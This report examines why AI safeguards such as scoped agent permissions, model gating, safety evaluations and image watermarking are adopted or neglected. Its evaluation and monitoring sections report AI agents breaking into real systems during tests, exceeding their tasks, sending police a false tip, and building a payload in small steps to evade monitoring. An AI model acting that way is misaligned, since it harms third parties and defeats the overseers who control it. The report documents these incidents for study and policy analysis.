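Checking permissions takes very little computing time. The core of Tallam's prototype made each decision in under ten microseconds, so 200 checks would take under two milliseconds. Tallam has not yet tested a complete system with live agents, but computing time is unlikely to be why developers don't adopt these checks.

The larger burden is the work of building the system. The operator of a tool has to divide its functions into separate permissions, issue short-lived tokens and record who authorised each action. The developer of an agent has to predict which permissions a task will need and handle the failure if one is missing. An API key, a secret string that a program uses in place of a password, is much easier to use because it works the first time and often covers everything an account can do.

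A developer who connects an agent to ten services with five permissions each could get it working with ten broad keys, whereas choosing permissions individually would take 50 decisions. If the developer leaves out a permission the agent needs, the task fails and the customer complains, but an unnecessary permission causes no visible problem until somebody exploits it.

The tool's operator and the agent's developer do the work of narrowing permissions, but most of the benefit goes to other people, such as Maria and the colleagues named in her appointments. Customers can't easily see whether they have done this work, so a careful developer may gain few sales from it. The same kind of externality leads websites to neglect password security. The argument is weaker for a company that runs its own agents on its own systems, because it benefits from its own work.

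The available evidence is consistent with this argument but doesn't measure how common the problem is. A review by Surapani and colleagues cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Agents often reach such tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The review also cites research that found MCP servers "frequently" running with broad access to their host computers. The review concludes that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

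The word "frequently" is much less precise than Gavazzi and colleagues' count of websites that offered MFA. To get a comparable figure for tool servers, researchers would need to contact a representative sample without credentials and count how many let them use a tool. The same test would work for self-hosted model servers, which companies and hobbyists run on their own machines. Researchers would need to measure permissions separately, because a server could require a login and still give every user far too much access.

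A mandate can make the harder route worthwhile. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, they will have to replace long-lived keys with short-lived credentials tied to the identity of the program using them. Anthropic can insist on this because its customers want the model. Developers of public tools face no such condition.

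### Models that anyone can download

Vetting works only if users' requests pass through a company that can refuse them. An open-weight model can be downloaded as a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model or retrain it to refuse less often. The developer can't check who these users are, read their requests or withdraw their access.

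Limits on agents still work in this case, because Maria's email provider would reject a request that her token doesn't cover, whichever model produced it.

If Anthropic or OpenAI turns someone away, they can use a downloadable model instead. So vetting users keeps a dangerous skill from attackers only while the best downloadable models remain clearly worse at it than the gated ones.

Open models also have benefits that gated ones lack. A company can run one without sending its data to anyone, whereas Anthropic's verification programme normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Nobody can take away a downloaded model either. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026 because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A security team with a downloaded model could have kept working, though criminals benefit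 from the same independence.

Gating gives a few companies considerable power over who can defend themselves with the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. O'Shei argues that it favours firms that can afford expensive contracts over the independent maintainers whose free software those firms depend on. That no longer fully describes the rules, since maintainers can apply as individuals to the lower tiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company normally lets individuals apply for its upper tiers, and only those allow exploit writing.

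Both companies have offered money to narrow the gap. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and open-source maintainers are among those eligible. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that work on open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These offers reduce the price but do not remove the identity checks or the wait.

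O'Shei accepts that gating gives defenders time before equally capable models become widely available. Whether defenders can use that time depends partly on how fast they can fix the flaws that models find. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws that could let an attacker gain greater control of a computer, all in the kernel of one popular operating system. Each flaw remains useful to attackers until someone writes a fix and users install it.

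## Safety evaluations before and after release

Developers decide which restrictions a model needs partly by testing what it can do. The results can give a developer a reason to hold the model back or add safeguards, though testing does not itself prevent misuse. The leading developers run many such tests, but most companies that sell AI agents have published no results.

### How a developer tests for dangerous capabilities

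A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates whether a model could seriously help someone to, for example, attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute summarises how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.5, its flagship model in spring 2026. The process went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI started from its safety framework, which defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability.
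2. It set tasks that stand in for real attacks. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a computer system. OpenAI also built 15 simulated networks for it to break into.
3. It tried to get the model's best performance by providing hacking tools and allowing many attempts. Outside researchers got a version that refused fewer requests.
4. It compared the scores with those of other models.
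5. It decided which level the model had reached.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but not Critical, because the model could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended real software by itself.

Getting a model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation, can change the result completely. Suppose that a model solves a task on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task. On its capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is then:

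1 − 0.9¹² = 72 per cent

A real attacker can also keep trying, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk.

Even careful tests may not show how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but that these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't, provide better evidence. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

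### What testing costs a developer

For an outside test, the developer chooses a tester, agrees on confidentiality terms and provides an unreleased version of the model. The tester runs its own tasks and reports what it finds. The developer usually reviews anything the tester wants to publish, and often includes its own summary of the findings in the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

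Safety evaluations take time. The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. If a developer released a new flagship model every four months, waiting three weeks for testing would take up about a sixth of the time between releases, though testing can overlap with other work.

OpenAI was already using the model widely within the company before outside testers finished, so its internal use went largely unassessed. This matters because some of the worst behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 appeared in internal use, after the company's tests had missed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a new rule that requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use.

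Testing also takes experts' time. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts examine how much Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers to 108 questions about laboratory procedures with answers from 19 PhD scientists.

Outside testers often need an unusually dangerous version of the model. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also showed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of its monitoring models. A leak could help attackers, which is a good reason for confidentiality agreements. Testers also need to protect their questions, because a test would become worthless if a developer kept the questions and trained its next model on them. Google told AISI that it does not log testers' work, and OpenAI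 deletes their work on request when technically possible.

If a safety evaluation gives an unwelcome result, the developer may have to delay a release or add expensive safeguards, which can cost more than the evaluation itself. A developer that skips the evaluation avoids these costs.

Bug bounties are a cheaper way to have outsiders test a model after release, because the developer pays only when someone succeeds. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that defeats the model's safeguards on all five of OpenAI's biology questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Both companies make participants sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little from these programmes.

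### What the makers of AI agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browsers that act for their users, and tools for automating office work. It found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

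The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents and kept those that met its criteria for autonomy, importance and public availability. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents, and a second person checked every entry. The team gave developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four agents. It did not test the agents.

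The method shows only what developers had published by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they saw no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. Some developers of these 25 agents may well have run tests and kept the results private. Private tests can still lead a developer to fix faults, but a customer choosing between two agents can't tell which developer ran them.

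The team also counted only information about the agent itself, not tests of the underlying model. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which the model developers do test, so the figures would look better if those tests counted. The stricter rule makes sense because a test of the model alone would not show, for example, whether a calendar assistant can email a stranger. That depends on the assistant's tools and permissions.

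Responsibility for testing the whole agent is often unclear. HubSpot, which sells software to sales and marketing teams, builds its agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure the agents. HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will use them for, and the customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot has reported a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but not the test's method or results. Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with no information for 66 per cent of the safety entries, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants.

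Lack of money or skill does not fully explain why safety results go unpublished. Nine of the 30 agents had published task performance scores, but Staufer and colleagues found that these same agents often lacked safety results. A high performance score helps to sell an agent, but a safety result may put buyers off.

### How nine developers scored

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies that develop AI models. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. One area, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models. A C in this area means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

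| Company | Risk assessment | Outside testers before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | OpenAI must approve findings from before release |
| Anthropic | C+ | UK AISI | Testers can publish after Anthropic's review |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Google publishes its own summary |
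| Meta | D+ | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research | Not specified |
| xAI | D- | Not specified | |
| Z.ai | F | None commissioned | |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | No public mention | |

Outside testers are not always independent. OpenAI and Google pay some of them, although both companies say the payment never depends on the result. The government institutes and METR have no financial ties to OpenAI. A company's review of the findings does not necessarily distort them, and METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

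The reviewers also looked for outside checks of the companies' own tests and found none for any of the nine flagship models. Such checks are possible, as Anthropic has shown with earlier work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models to be very low, and Anthropic published METR's independent review with it. But the report covered models in use in summer 2025, not the one the institute graded.

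Disclosure alone does not earn a good grade on the index. Z.ai answered the survey, said it had commissioned no outside tests, and got an F. It had published a score on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws that Anthropic uses to assess risk, but presented it only as a measure of skill. The index is still open to the objection that it rewards disclosure, since the institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one and can't verify what companies say.

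The grades also depend on the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the panelists share serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute let them decide how much weight to give each indicator. A different panel might have given higher grades, especially for plans to control future systems. It would be less likely to change the companies' order in risk assessment, where those with an F had published almost nothing to assess. Small differences in the overall grades mean little. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

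Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This objection is fair for controls but weaker for testing, because a developer can test an open model before release like any other. The developer also has more reason to test it, since it can't withdraw the model later.

### Why four developers weakened their promises to pause

A test matters more if the developer has promised in advance to act on the result. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy set capability levels and the safeguards required for each, and included a commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI can adjust its requirements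 if a competitor behaves differently. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

In its February post about the new policy, Anthropic gives several reasons for restructuring its commitments but does not mention the pause. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

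The last reason is a strong argument against promising those particular safeguards. Uncertain test results are a weaker argument against promising to pause, because a company can decide in advance to treat an unclear result as a dangerous one. Anthropic says it did this when it added safeguards to models that might have crossed a threshold.

Competition is probably the hardest problem. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and the public benefits much less if its rivals continue. If every company waits for the others to pause first, none of them will. Websites faced a similar problem with passwords, since the first site to change its login took on the largest burden. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

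OpenAI paused some training in August and September 2026 after problems with its own models, so a company may pause even when its promise to do so has been weakened. It could also choose when to resume.

The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biology questions to comply, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, an outside review of the report. These requirements make it easier for outsiders to criticise the company's decisions, but don't oblige it to stop.

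### When a test affects real people

Testing can do harm, particularly in cybersecurity, where testers switch off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner.

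Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing records for METR, it noticed that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

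A government tester, the UK's AISI, had a similar problem when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge and deliberately left internet access on, its usual practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

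In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. But in one case, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

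*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic and others impossible. Google had already left out two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because they needed the internet. Developers can build copies of websites instead, but this takes more work, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the site is a copy.

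### What changed under new laws

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

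Companies can sign a related code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations and to give qualified outside testers enough access, information and time. They can skip outside testing if the model has already been proven comparably safe, or if they can't find suitable testers after reasonable efforts.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved. These assessments follow the developer's own framework, so a developer with a narrow framework has less to report. A company that used no outside testers can comply by saying so. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company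 met its obligations under the framework it wrote itself.

There is more evidence of new documents than of new testing. Five of the nine companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta also ran more internal and outside tests, a real change in behaviour, but the institute's reviewers linked its new attitude to risk with a change of leadership. Uplift trials seem to have become rarer. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and the institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since GPT-5. The EU code lists such trials only as one example of a suitable method.

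The institute finished collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained its powers, so its grades can't reflect the effect of those powers. The changes to testing since then, such as Anthropic's ban on live web access, followed incidents, and neither Anthropic nor AISI has attributed them to the law. A direct order from the US Commerce Department worked much faster. In June, the department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

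Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

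## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated images

Outsiders can check whether an image generator marks its output by generating an image and looking for a mark, whereas they mostly depend on developers' own accounts of how they test their models. In 2025, researchers checked 50 popular image generators this way and found that 19 added a mark that software can read.

### What each kind of mark survives

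A hidden watermark is too faint for people to notice. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The company turns a short message, such as the name of its model, into a string of ones and zeros (bits), with spare bits in case of damage.
2. A secret key determines how the software turns those bits into a pattern.
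3. The software adds the pattern to the finished picture, or builds it in while generating the picture.
4. A detector that has the key reads the bits back and compares them with the expected ones.

The detector has to tolerate some errors, because compression and cropping damage the pattern. Suppose that a watermark has 32 bits and the detector accepts any image in which at least 28 match. In an ordinary photo, each bit has an even chance of matching. Adding up the ways in which 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits can be wrong gives the chance of a false positive:

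(1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960) ÷ 2³² ≈ 1 in 100,000

A platform that checked 100 million genuine photos a day would wrongly label about 1,000 of them as AI-generated. Requiring all 32 bits to match would almost eliminate these mistakes, but the platform would then miss any watermark with even one damaged bit.

Metadata is easier to add than a watermark because it is separate from the picture. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. C2PA, a standard whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony, adds a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has changed the record. But the signature cannot stop someone from deleting the record, and a screenshot does not copy it.

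A visible label is a logo or a few words in the picture itself. Viewers can see it without a detector, but anyone can crop it out or paint over it.

| What happens to the image | Hidden watermark | Signed metadata | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression or resizing | Usually survives | Survives if the software copies it | Survives |
| Screenshot | Often survives | Lost | Survives |
| Upload to social media | Often survives | Usually lost | Survives |
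| Cropping | Depends on the method | Survives if the software copies it | Lost if it is in the part cut off |
| Deliberate removal | Possible, with some skill | Easy | Easy |

Hidden watermarks vary in strength. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that Google's SynthID survives over 99 per cent of common edits, and that one academic method survives even when the picture is printed and photographed.

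### The test of 50 generators

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) chose generators that an ordinary person would be likely to find. They took ten companies with their own models from Google's search results, and 30 other generators from the top results in Google and Apple's App Store. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Five of these were the most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the page, and five were trending apps.

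The team generated at least two images with each system. One prompt asked for a PhD student and the other for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then read each file's metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, searched the companies' documentation and code, and looked for visible labels.

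| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers using their own models | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 |
| Apps built on a named outside model | 15 | 6 (40%) | 1 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0 |
| Apps that do not name their model | 15 | 3 (20%) | 1 |
| **All** | **50** | **19 (38%)** | **4 (8%)** |

The abstract calls the marking in these 19 systems "adequate", which seems too favourable because five of them marked only some of their images and another six used only ordinary metadata. Excluding those leaves eight systems, or 16 per cent. However, the count may be too low, because the team may have missed watermarks that have no public detector and lost some metadata when saving images from sites without a download button.

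The figure for visible labels also depends on whether removable labels count. The original 8 per cent excludes five systems whose labels users could switch off or pay to remove. The revised version, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), and the journal article, *Missing the Mark* (2026), include these systems and report 18 per cent from the same underlying results. The 8 per cent figure is the better measure of protection, because someone who wants to deceive people will remove a label if they can.

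Of the systems run by model developers, 80 per cent marked their images, compared with 28 per cent (11 of 40) of the other systems. Marks often fail to pass from a model to the apps built on it. Many of the apps used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which offer free watermarking software, but the team could not detect that watermark in many of those apps. None of the five models the team tried directly on Hugging Face marked its images.

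Because many apps depend on a few models, a watermark built into those models could reach most of the apps at once, much as browser makers made a new login method available to every website. But someone who downloads a model can try to remove its watermark.

### Who pays for a mark and who benefits

The company that makes an image generator has to build and maintain the watermark, and it may lose customers who want images that pass as real. Most of the benefit goes instead to the public and to platforms that want to know whether the images they show are AI-generated.

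Some large developers have their own reasons to mark images. Google and X run platforms that fake images can degrade, and developers want to keep AI images out of their training data because training on them can make models worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that such interests explain why the big companies lead in marking images. This would also explain why eight of the ten used machine-readable marks but only two added a visible label. Customers rarely notice a machine-readable mark, but a logo in the corner spoils the picture.

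Three apps put visible marks on free images and removed them for paying subscribers, so a forger could get an unmarked image by buying a subscription.

A company that wants to help viewers may achieve little by marking its images if few platforms check for marks, and platforms have little reason to build detectors while few images have marks. Suppose half of all AI images have a readable mark, and platforms that check for marks carry half of all AI images. Viewers will then see a label on about a quarter of AI images. If a generator that produces 1 per cent of AI images starts marking them, that share rises by only half a percentage point.

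*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms would also have to treat a missing metadata record as suspicious to deter people from deleting it. This is reasonable only if genuine photos have such records too, so camera makers and photo-editing companies would also have to support them.

### The marking rules in Europe and China

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, but a July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That extension has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), and companies that don't comply risk fines.

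People who use AI to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose that they did so. But the Act exempts people acting in a private capacity, and this exemption may cover a large share of social media users.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that sign it can expect regulators to focus on whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission (2026) reported that 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Of the ten model developers in the 2025 test, only OpenAI and Google had signed. However, signatures are a poor measure of which companies mark their images, since Adobe, Midjourney and xAI had not signed but were already marking theirs in 2025.

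The Act does not require a shared test of how well marks work, an independent audit, or a detector outside the company's control. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) warns that marking could therefore become a "compliance ritual". A company could add a weak mark that satisfies a regulator but few platforms read.

China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and go further in some respects. They require visible labels and metadata for AI-generated content and give platforms duties, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). They also prohibit malicious removal of the labels. A legal commentary from CREATe explains that the EU's marking duty, by contrast, does not bind outsiders who write software to strip marks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that the Chinese duties also help the state control content.

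### Did the European duty change anything?

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the duty began for new systems. Fifteen of the files, from nine of the tools, had machine-readable marks.

This looks like a huge improvement on 38 per cent, but most of the ten tools came from large developers, and eight of the ten developers in the earlier test already marked their images. The team did not retest the smaller apps, where most of the gaps were. Five tools appear in both tests, which allows a fairer comparison of their images:

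| Tool | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Signed metadata | Signed metadata and hidden watermark |
| Adobe Firefly | Signed metadata | Signed metadata |
| Gemini | Ordinary metadata and hidden watermark | Signed metadata and hidden watermark |
| Runway | Signed metadata | Signed metadata and hidden watermark |
| Grok (xAI) | Ordinary metadata | Signed metadata |

All five marked their images both times, but four now use stronger marks. ChatGPT and Runway images had Google's SynthID watermark, so one detector can recognise images from three competing companies. The approaching duty may have prompted these changes. However, some of the companies may have planned them anyway, and systems already on the market still had until December to comply.

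The clearest sign that the duty changed a company's behaviour is that in August Anthropic began watermarking the text its Claude models write. *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, attributes this to the EU law. The United Nations University notes that Anthropic at first marked text only from models launched on or after 2 August, the law's dividing line. Anthropic did so worldwide, so the European rule also affected users elsewhere.

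Now that the extension has ended, a new count that included the small apps would be much better evidence. China's rules have been in force longer, but there seems to be no comparable count of Chinese generators before and after they took effect.

### Whether platforms read the marks

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also uploaded their files to four social media platforms and waited 24 hours for an automatic label.

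| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| **All** | **36 of 59 (61%)** |

The two files without machine-readable marks explain little of the shortfall, because platforms labelled only 65 per cent of uploads of the other files (34 of 52). Results also varied greatly between tools. Platforms labelled all seven uploads from Gemini but only one of seven from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, even though Kling's files had both metadata and a visible watermark. The platforms may have missed the metadata because it was not in the standard C2PA format.

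When the team downloaded the files again, most of the original marks were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read had survived. Companies that rely on metadata alone are therefore using a mark that the platforms often remove.

Detection may be improving. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) cites a study from earlier that year by the online publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled only 14 per cent of test uploads, though that study used different files. But performance is unreliable. YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in Indicator's March test, then missed the one OpenAI video it received in September.

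Platforms did worse at labelling what people actually post. The team examined 400 posts found in late August with search terms such as "war" and "police", and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes. Only 14 of these, or 33 per cent, had a label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 47 per cent, and the team probably missed the most convincing fakes. Some users may also have removed the marks before posting.

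### If marks can be removed, are they worth adding?

Companies may have neglected marking partly because they doubted that it would work. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, argued that watermarking might not be feasible or effective for some types of media. Cao and colleagues describe how attackers can erase an image's watermark by running the image through another AI model. Attackers can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photo to make it look fake. Forgers can avoid watermarks altogether by using a downloadable model that doesn't add them.

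These are good reasons not to rely on marks against determined forgers, but weaker reasons to leave marks off altogether, because many people share AI images without trying to hide their origin. Doubt about the technology is also unlikely to be the main cause of low adoption. The companies that develop image models should know the weaknesses of watermarks best, yet they were the most likely to mark their images. Doubts about hidden watermarks also cannot explain why visible labels were even rarer. The 2025 team attributed that to the labels' effect on users' experience, not to cost or technical difficulty.

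A stronger objection to partial marking is that when few generators mark their images, viewers may trust fakes because they have no label. Research cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* found that labels on some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

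## AI safeguards rated on the same scale, and where the comparison fails

The twelve benefits below adapt the 2012 list to AI safeguards. They keep its three-part structure, with protection in place of security.

| Group | Benefit | A safeguard has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Users | No extra steps | People do nothing they would not otherwise do |
| | Few false positives | It rarely blocks, flags or interrupts harmless work |
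| | Quick recovery | Someone it wrongly blocks can carry on within minutes |
| Deployers | Negligible cost per use | Computing, staff and fees add almost nothing to each use |
| | Fits existing systems | The deployer can add it without rebuilding its products |
| | Works alone | It needs no other organisation's cooperation |
| | Mature | Organisations use it widely and know how well it works |
| | Open to all | Anyone can use it without a licence or special access |
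| Protection | Measured effect | Studies of real use show that it greatly reduces harm |
| | Resists adversaries | A person or AI system determined to get around it usually fails |
| | Checkable | Outsiders can confirm that it works without the developer's permission |
| | Works on downloaded models | It still protects when people run a model themselves |

The next table rates the five AI safeguards. "Approval" means that a person approves each of an agent's actions, "access" covers vetting users and limiting agents' permissions, and "marking" means putting machine-readable marks on images. The ratings are judgements made for this report, and nobody has cross-checked them the way the 2012 team cross-checked theirs.

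| Benefit | No safeguard | Approval | Monitoring | Access | Evaluations | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra steps | Yes | No | Yes | Almost | Yes | Yes |
| Few false positives | Yes | No | Almost | Almost | Yes | Yes |
| Quick recovery | Yes | Yes | Almost | No | Yes | Almost |
| Negligible cost per use | Yes | Yes | Almost | Almost | Almost | Yes |
| Fits existing systems | Yes | Yes | Almost | No | Yes | Almost |
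| Works alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost | Almost | No |
| Mature | Yes | Yes | Almost | Almost | Almost | Almost |
| Open to all | Yes | Yes | Almost | Yes | Almost | Almost |
| Measured effect | No | No | Almost | No | No | No |
| Resists adversaries | No | No | Almost | Almost | No | No |
| Checkable | No | Almost | No | Almost | Almost | Yes |
| Works on downloaded models | No | Yes | No | Almost | Almost | No |

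Having no safeguard earns all eight user and deployer benefits by definition, because there is nothing to install, pay for or wait for. Passwords got full marks for deployability in much the same way. So it means little that none of the five safeguards dominates doing nothing.

The protection ratings are more informative. RSA's SecurID token was awkward and expensive, but it achieved ten of the eleven security benefits. The five AI safeguards together received a clear Yes on only two of 20 protection ratings. Login researchers were trying to explain why people neglected methods that worked, but nobody has yet shown how well most AI safeguards work.

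### Disputed ratings

Approval prompts get a No for false positives because users approve 97 per cent of them, so nearly every prompt delays work the user is happy to allow. They get a Yes for cost only because the user's time counts under "no extra steps" instead. An employer who pays for that time could reasonably change the cost rating to No.

Evaluations get full marks from users because a test doesn't block anyone's request. Restrictions based on the results count under monitoring or access. Evaluations get an "Almost" for maturity because Anthropic admitted in February that the science of evaluation cannot yet give conclusive answers.

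Access controls are hard to rate because the column combines vetting, which fails on downloaded models, with limits on an agent's permissions, which still work on them. On maturity, Surapani and colleagues call the underlying principles well established, but cite surveys that found the protocols connecting agents immature in how they handle security and identity.

Monitoring gets an "Almost" for resisting adversaries. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI coding agent that built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI noticed this, but outside testers later found ways agents could have evaded its monitoring.

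*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) supports two of the No ratings for resisting adversaries. It warns of "fictional human oversight", in which reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to object. It also points out that an attacker can spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages, so a test of single answers will miss it.

The ratings also depend on what each safeguard is compared with. Claude Code's users already had approval prompts, and auto mode has fewer steps and false positives than those. Its main disadvantages are that it is newer and that users have to trust Anthropic's classifier. Switching from prompts to auto mode is much easier to accept than adding a safeguard where there was none.

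### A few developers decide for many users

Thousands of websites each had to decide whether to offer a second login step, and then each user had to decide whether to use it. Anthropic, by contrast, changed the starting mode for most Claude Code subscribers with one decision. Employers can do the same on a smaller scale. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

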